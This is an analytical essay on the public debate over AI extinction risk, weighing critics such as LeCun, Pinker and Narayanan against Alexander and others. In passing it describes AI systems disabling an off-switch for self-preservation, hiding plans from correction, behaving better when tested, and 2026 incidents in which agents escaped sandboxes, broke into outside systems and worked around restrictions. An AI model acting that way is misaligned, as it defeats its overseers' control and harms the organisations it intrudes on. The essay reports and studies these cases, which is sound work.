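### A myth that the industry believes

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had voiced the same fear for years. In his view, reporters assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, which let the industry set the terms of the debate. The industry drew on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivated the image of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Their brilliance implied that their inventions must be terribly dangerous. Ball's charge doesn't require anyone to be lying, because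 he thinks the companies have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He argues that the right response is to challenge the framing rather than argue about probabilities.

Proof that the companies are sincere does not refute this argument, and Philip Ball is surely right that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on its effects on society. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) offers some support. It analyses the public safety documents of leading AI companies and describes how the companies use them to establish their own authority and legitimacy. Its method, critical discourse analysis, is a close reading of how texts create and justify power. This method can show how a company talks about safety, but not whether the company's claims are true.

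The charge's weak point is its claim that the industry imposed the story. Philip Ball's own examples of earlier warnings come from a philosopher, a physicist, and Yudkowsky and Soares, whose institute wants the industry to stop. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The industry seems instead to have taken up a fear that outsiders had raised, and given it money and prestige. The history of how the outsiders' idea became famous doesn't show whether they were right.

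### Karpf's argument that sincerity is not enough

Unlike critics who dismiss the warnings as advertising, Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, though he doesn't extend this belief to Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. Karpf therefore expects him to revise his proposals whenever they hinder the company.

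Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. The company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn as much, he argues, their salaries will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks this is less like bank supervision than like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

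This argument is harder to answer than the others because it makes no claim about secret motives. But Karpf probably underrates publicity. An evaluator that cannot fine a company can still embarrass it in front of customers and legislators if the evaluator is free to publish. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff now had employee-like access and that it could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. That is a real improvement on a vague promise, but it includes no penalty that Anthropic cannot waive. Freedom to publish also does not guarantee honesty, since Arthur Andersen was free to publish an honest opinion of Enron's accounts and did not.

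In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also doubts that good intentions make much difference. Some technologists want America to race ahead in order to dominate, while others want careful companies to race ahead so that they have time for safety work before reckless ones catch up. Buterin finds the second group far more thoughtful in tone, but thinks the two plans amount to "basically the exact same thing", because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

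### Alexander's reply

Alexander replies to the cynics that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies on outside experts such as Hinton, Bengio and the respondents to the AI Impacts survey, who were mostly academics. He also lists people who left the industry. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

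This shows that people with nothing to sell are worried too. It doesn't quite show that they are as worried as people inside the companies, because Alexander gives no comparable figures for insiders. The people who left are not fully independent either, since companies with a reputation for caring about safety probably attracted staff who were already concerned, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But their departures are good evidence of sincerity, because people rarely give up large sums of money to promote a former employer.

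Alexander's historical evidence is strong in Amodei's case. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. It is hard to believe that he invented a fear to promote a company he would found eight years later. Business interests may still influence when he publicises his fears.

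One of Alexander's own stories, taken from the New Yorker, helps Karpf. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, suggested avoiding an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei led the faction that favoured safety and Brockman the one that favoured business, and Brockman usually won. So some people at the company were sincerely worried, but they usually lost to commercial pressure.

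The events of September are a reasonable test of whether the plots would be dumb. On the day that Castillo and Chan reported Beijing's reply, the Associated Press also ran a headline saying that AI stocks had plunged after the calls to slow the industry. The president dismissed the warnings, and members of Congress demanded new rules. This would be a dismal result for an advertising campaign. The evidence is imperfect, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, and a call to slow down may alarm investors more than a general remark that AI is dangerous. The capture charge also holds up better than the advertising charge, because it makes sense for a company that expects regulation anyway to propose its own draft first.

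None of the three claims answers Karpf, who had already granted that Amodei is sincere. Alexander (2026) comes closer to Karpf's question in a later essay, *Against SURA*, where he argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own and raise awareness, whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their lead over less careful ones lasts, and to use the time for alignment research. He says this plan requires, among other things, making sure that the companies actually give up their lead when the time comes. Karpf's point is that they won't unless somebody can force them to. Alexander could fairly reply that his plan is meant for a world where governments have failed to stop the race, and where the penalties Karpf wants may not exist either.

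### How much a motive weakens testimony

Suppose that some signers do have a financial motive. An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how far this should discount their signatures. Imagine a reader who starts out 20% confident that the danger is real. A researcher with no stake in the matter then signs a statement, and the reader thinks that such a person would sign with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a new confidence of

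(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

If the signer is instead an executive who profits from alarm, the probabilities might be 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The result is then

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%.

The executive's signature is much weaker evidence, because the executive would quite likely have signed even if there were no danger. But it still raises the reader's confidence a little. That confidence would stay at 20% only if the executive were equally likely to sign whether or not there was a danger, and it would fall only if the executive were more likely to sign when there was none. A wish for profit doesn't explain why that would be so. A motive is therefore a good reason to give somebody's word little weight, but not to believe the opposite.

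Ten such executives would raise the reader's confidence to about 82% if each had decided independently. But they share a motive and may be following one another, in which case ten signatures are little more evidence than one. The same caution applies to the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, many of whom share an employer.

### The critics' own interests

Critics who argue from motive must accept scrutiny of their own motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined the people who attacked AI safety advocates on Twitter after Coxon's resignation. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with links to AI safety, is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is connected to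 the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the AI industry supports, such as Leading the Future.

Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He admits that AI safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. Because he searched for accounts that were promoting the backlash, he can't say whether industry money is more common among them than among people who warn about AI. The sudden spike doesn't prove coordination, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views and would have provoked angry replies anyway.

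Several prominent skeptics have commercial interests. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Palihapitiya is an investor who co-hosts a podcast that Johnston links to the White House and an industry-affiliated political group. David Sacks, who blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers.

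To use invented numbers again, suppose that an investor who would lose money from regulation would deny the danger with probability 0.9 if it were not real and 0.7 if it were. The denial would lower a reader's confidence that the danger is real only slightly, from 20% to about 16%. Critics without such a stake deserve more weight, and financial interest is no reason to dismiss Karpf's point about penalties or Philip Ball's about expertise. The fact that LeCun has a company also does not refute his argument that engineers can keep AI systems under control, which anyone can assess without taking his word for it.

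## The argument that AI systems will stay under human control

Yann LeCun thinks the people who warn about the danger of AI believe their warnings but are wrong. In an interview that Forlini (2026) published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he rejected the idea that the warnings are a clever sales pitch, calling them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". His opinion of the danger did not change when he left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had already quoted him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

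The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker comes to a similar conclusion from the study of the mind. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward showmanship, but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". The two then argued in print.

LeCun and Pinker each make several arguments, which overlap. Put together, they come to something like this:

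- An intelligent machine will not want to dominate anyone unless somebody builds that wish into it.
- Intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities that depend on knowledge of the world, so more of it does not bring unlimited power.
- Language models lack abilities that a dangerous agent would need.
- Engineers find and correct faults as they build, so an uncontrollable system will not arrive by surprise.

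These reasons for confidence are mostly separate, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others. A machine with terrible goals would do only minor harm if it had little power, or if it was powerful but its engineers fixed it in time.

### No wish to dominate

Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, but it doesn't supply the end. Humans often want power because they evolved through competition, but machines don't have to be developed that way. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in Scientific American in 2019. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination".

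Readers who discussed that exchange under the title *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had missed the argument he was attacking. They have a point, because most pessimists agree with him that intelligence and goals are separate, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis. Pessimists worry because a very capable machine could then have almost any goal, including a bad one. They also argue, from instrumental convergence, that a machine with a harmless goal could have reasons to seize resources and resist being switched off.

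Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Now suppose it could disable its switch at the start, which would take a moment and cut its success rate from 90% to 89%. If the robot picks whichever plan is most likely to deliver coffee, it will disable the switch, because 89% is more than 81%. It does this because it can't fetch coffee while it is off, not because it fears death or wants power. Being switched off would also stop it from doing nearly any other errand. Similar reasoning applies to money and computing power, which are useful for most purposes.

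The argument assumes that the machine chooses actions by comparing their expected results, that it knows about the switch, and that nothing in its goal counts against disabling the switch. LeCun has long disputed the third assumption. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, he replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In the example, if fetching the coffee is worth one point, a penalty of more than 0.08 points for touching the switch would change the robot's choice.

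However, a penalty for touching the switch doesn't stop a robot from talking its owner out of pressing it. The designer would have to anticipate every way the robot could avoid being switched off. Modern developers also train language models by rewarding behaviour rather than writing down their goals as a formula. They hope that a model has learned what they meant, but can't easily check that its goals include the penalty. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for this reason that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

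Still, the coffee robot example shows only that a machine would have some reason to resist, not how strong that reason would be. A robot on a small errand gains almost nothing from a second data centre, while a system told to make as much money as possible gains a great deal. So I think the pessimists are right that Pinker's premise doesn't make AI safe, but having "almost any goal" isn't enough to make it lethal.

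### Intelligence is not a single quantity

Pinker's second argument is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a single scale running from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, approached the subject from the related idea that intelligence has diminishing returns.

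In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

He also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 critics noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two others. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 solved this one. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". An internal OpenAI model has since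 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A bad forecasting record doesn't refute a theory, but Pinker should have been able to use his theory to predict which problems would stay hard, and those predictions seem to have been wrong.

Alexander then argues that intelligence does behave somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. The AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

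The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks because later models are larger and have had more training of every kind, so their abilities would rise together even if nothing else linked them. This hardly matters for Alexander's forecast, since the next model will be larger too, but it matters more for the claim that a system that is superhuman at mathematics will also be superhuman at, say, manipulating a government.

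None of this answers Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program has all the rules and can play itself millions of times in an afternoon, while no one, however intelligent, can learn that quickly whether a drug causes cancer after ten years.

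The need to run experiments does limit how fast a machine could advance, but it is less reassuring as a limit on power, because people have to run them too. To win a conflict, a machine would only have to know more than its opponents or use the same knowledge better.

Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, an AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points".

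The story is easy to criticize because a detailed story is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates. Alexander could be wrong about the biological weapons and the year and still be right to worry. The jibe about decimal points is fairer, but it applies to both men. Calling a scenario preposterous also assigns it a probability, and Pinker has no better data for his estimate than Alexander has.

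Robbins observes that the two sides disagree mostly about the nature of AI. By her account, both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and oppose a ban. However, Alexander says elsewhere that he would prefer a global pause.

### What language models lack

LeCun's third premise concerns today's technology. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that language models capture knowledge from text, images and video but have no reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. He added that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Jo (2026) covered the event in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, as did other reporters. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes an earlier talk in Paris, where he said that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models.

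In Seoul, Yann LeCun said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software development it only reproduces what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

AI companies do their research largely by writing software, so a system that is inventive at software can help build its successor. Attackers also need software to break into computers. The clumsiness of robots offers some protection against a machine that has to act physically, but less against one that works through computers or pays people to act for it.

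A second difficulty is that LeCun is trying to build what he says is missing. AMI Labs works on world models, which predict how the physical world will change after an action. Jo explains that such a system could plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal instead of predicting the next word. Such planning is very close to the first assumption in the coffee example. If LeCun is right about language models, the danger may be further off than the pessimists think, but his company's success would bring it closer.

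Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and Inria in France, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, harmless as one topic of conversation but very harmful as the main one. He says fear of superintelligence is common among young company employees who have never developed real products for real people, and not among researchers. His claim about young employees may well be true of the people he has met, but his claim about researchers doesn't fit the AI Impacts surveys of published researchers, or the views of Hinton and Bengio.

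### Finding faults in time

LeCun's fourth premise matters most, because if it is true, people could be safe even if the other three are false. He says AI will improve gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. He told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. In Paris he compared AI with email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with.

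Aircraft show how well safety standards can work, but those standards depend on regulators who approve a design before it carries passengers, investigators who study crashes in detail, and manufacturers who must act on the findings. AI has much less of this oversight. LeCun's comparison of AI to aircraft therefore supports him only if such standards exist for AI, a condition he states himself.

The method also relies on people surviving the failures and noticing them. Unlike an aircraft, a language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. The cheating model described in the Singapore Consensus learned to hide its plans when its developer tried to correct it. Faults hidden in this way will not always appear as gradually as LeCun expects.

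In 2023 he made a more specific prediction about people, which events in 2026 tested. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) quotes him as confident that humans "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems without first testing them thoroughly in sandboxes, or closed software environments.

### The models that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Another OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations, and the companies had intended to keep the tests contained.

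LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Korman (2026) goes further in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, arguing that the laboratories' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" makes such ordinary failures worse.

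Much of this is hard to dispute. A better sandbox would have stopped the agents, whatever they were trying to do. But LeCun's explanation weakens his own prediction. The companies did test their systems in sandboxes, as he had said they would, but they built the sandboxes badly.

Bengio draws the opposite lesson. In *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told AFP that autonomous agents are the central threat and that AI needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Some of the best evidence for a fault in the models comes from Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four cases in which Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued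 their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. LeCun could fairly reply that a model that believes its developer is not rebelling, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The two readings are fairly close. An agent that does what someone asked, but by means that person would have forbidden, is not aligned in the sense of pursuing what its developers intend. Its behavior is also roughly what the coffee example predicts, since the robot in that example never disobeys an instruction either. But the four cases show no sign of a model acting to preserve itself or gather power for later. They are evidence that models will ignore a boundary to finish a task, but they fall well short of showing that models would take over a country.

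Researchers could help separate the readings by putting a model in a properly sealed environment, telling it truthfully which actions are off limits, and giving it clear signs that a target belongs to an outside organisation. If LeCun is right that the agents only did what they were asked, models in this position should stop. If they carry on, better containment would limit the harm without correcting the behaviour. Stopping would be weaker evidence than carrying on, because a model might stop only because it suspected a test.

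The record of ordinary use avoids part of that problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported in October further unintended actions on real websites, some of them outside any evaluation. Anthropic called their impact minimal, but in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That favours the view that something is wrong with the models as well as with the sandboxes. The incident register that the scientists' letter of October 2026 proposes would provide more evidence. If LeCun is right, entries should become rare once companies have repaired their test environments, even as the models grow more capable.

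### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out what evidence would bring people concerned about AI and skeptics closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project. The institute recruited 11 people from each side. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical skeptic spent about 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

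| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After that work, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The skeptics had heard the arguments, and their median chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with the concerned group's 88%. Neither unfamiliarity with the arguments nor doubt about AI's progress therefore explains the gap well. These skeptics relied little on LeCun's third premise, and more on the rarity of catastrophes in general and an expectation that people would respond to problems as they arose.

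Rosenberg and colleagues also asked each side to look for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change its mind. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics more, and its absence would somewhat reassure the concerned group. But participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. The incidents of 2026 do not answer the question, because breaking into an outside computer is only part of the ability it covers.

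The study had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. It suggests that more discussion would not be enough to resolve the disagreement. The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, over which the skeptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Some of their apparent disagreement was about timing and about which outcomes count.

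The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from hundreds of people over several years. It will show whether opinions change, but it does not pair opponents and have them look for the source of their disagreement. The exchange between Pinker and Alexander pairs opponents, but it has no agreed questions and no record of their estimates before and after. Pinker suggested in his first letter that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. If he and Alexander agreed on a few such predictions, they would have the start of a successor.

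### What they would do instead

LeCun's first priority is to build a different kind of machine. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that AMI Labs uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a simplified description of what will happen next instead of every detail. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed that such a system should plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the one with the lowest "cost". Designers would fix part of that cost permanently so that the machine could not change it through learning.

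This design addresses one complaint about language models, since the designers would write down at least some of the goals, but they would still have to choose the right ones. A rule against harming people works only if the machine's simplified description of the world represents harm accurately, including kinds of harm nobody thought of. Bengio, who disagrees with LeCun about almost everything else here, is also looking for a safer design. His nonprofit, LawZero, has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to develop one, according to AFP.

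The second priority is ordinary engineering, which means secure sandboxes, competent security staff, and testing standards. LeCun said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can keep the risk from agents under control, as 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). A pessimist would also want these measures but would call them insufficient. The signers of the October letter want an international body to enforce them, and it is not obvious why someone who admires the safety of jets should object.

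LeCun's third priority is openness, which means that researchers publish their work and companies let anyone download their models. On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's first AI safety summit, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun and Andrew Ng signed it, so the skeptics have a consensus statement of their own. It admits that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

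In Paris, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press. He wants many AI assistants with different biases, for the same reason people want many newspapers. He therefore supports Project Tapestry, in which organisations would train a shared open model without handing over their data.

Outside scrutiny does find faults, and if the four premises are right that no model is very dangerous, releasing one openly carries little risk. But the comparison with printing assumes that AI only spreads knowledge, and AI, unlike a book, can break into a company's computers. Openness also weakens another of LeCun's assurances. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models, meaning adjust them with further training, so that they don't give dangerous answers. Anyone who has downloaded a model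 can fine-tune it again to remove that protection, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

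## The argument that AI will spread slowly and can be governed like other technologies

Yann LeCun trusts engineers to keep AI under control, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly people and organisations change. They set out their position in April 2025 in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics" at a conference in Seoul in July 2026, in a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). That is a fair description of their view of the technology, but they are risk skeptics because they consider the risk of extinction too speculative to base policy on.

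Four claims carry most of the weight:

- AI changes the world through use, and important uses spread over decades.
- At the tasks that bring power, AI acting alone will not do much better than people working with AI.
- Organisations hand important decisions to a system only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.
- The best defences against misuse and malfunction lie outside the model, where the harm would occur.

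From these they conclude that governments should prepare society to absorb harm, and should not try to limit who has powerful AI.

### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Methods are techniques, such as language models, that determine what AI can do. Applications are the products that companies build with those methods. Adoption happens when people change how they work to use those products. A better method can appear suddenly, but a law firm still has to buy a product built on it, learn when to distrust that product, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

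Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by installing it in their old buildings. The gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

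Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Debating Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summed up the reasons, which are that developers have to wait while a system gathers real-world experience and that people may not want to be its test subjects. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice, much as game-playing programs do, but needed more than two decades rather than a few hours. Hospitals also have good reason for caution. Epic sold them a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests and then missed two-thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, in which case the doctor didn't need the warning.

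People can adopt a technology quickly but still use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

In his Seoul talk, Narayanan added that reliability is a separate obstacle. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. If it fails at random, a job made up of five tasks will succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nobody will know in advance which jobs to check.

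### Why they reject extinction estimates and superintelligence

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of a future one. Published estimates of the risk are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The gap that remained between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project fits this criticism well.

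They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the question. So they want governments to pay for better evidence before they restrict anyone. The comparison offers limited comfort, because astronomers can measure an asteroid years before it arrives, and nobody can promise as much notice of a dangerous AI system.

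A policymaker also can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, cautiously, that governments encourage companies to release models for anyone to download. They admit that this would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose the benefit in the first case is B, the cost in the second is C, and the probability of the second case is p. On a simple cost-benefit test, the policy is worthwhile only if

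(1 − p)B > pC.

If the harm is 100 times the benefit (an invented figure), the policy is justified only if p is below about 1%. Anyone who recommends it on these grounds is assuming that p is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong test. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious reply, but people who fear an open release can say that nobody asked for their consent to it either.

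"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have far more power than their ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. The paper counts AI among those tools, so it compares AI alone with people using AI, and it expects people using AI to keep up almost everywhere. For example, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, whereas most writing on this subject offers no testable predictions. But the paper concedes that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and it offers no general way to tell beforehand which other activities will turn out like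 chess.

### What they think of the statements

Soon after the pause letter came out, they attacked it in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), published in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time. Their complaint was partly about present harms and partly that the letter treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning. Language models are orders of magnitude cheaper to build, they wrote, the know-how is widespread, and a model about as good as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted product safety and consumer protection law instead, with different rules for a search engine and a medical adviser. The laptop example shows that nobody can recall small models, but the letter asked for a pause on the largest training runs, and the example doesn't show that this was impossible. Techdirt, a technology news site, quoted Narayanan as calling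 the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", although he also tweeted that they were valid long-term concerns.

Narayanan answered the extinction statement with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that long before an AI could go rogue, a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage. They also argued, as most pessimists would, that if the signers really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated.

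In their reply, the three also called for the precautionary principle, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argued two years later that precaution suits AI poorly because nobody can identify its risks before people use it. The three also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems, and strong public support is one of the two conditions the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets for lifting its proposed ban. The rest of that statement fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's views, because it asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, which they had called incoherent six months earlier.

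In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and therefore rely mainly on slowing capabilities. They grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time". The signers of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the option of slowing down for much the same reason, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about emphasis.

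### An early call for professional standards

Other critics wanted to regulate AI like an ordinary technology well before 2025. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, a professional body for computing, published a counter-letter with about 1,300 signers. They called AI a force for good and denied that it threatened humanity's existence. They asked for professional and technical standards for people in AI jobs, supported by a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation.

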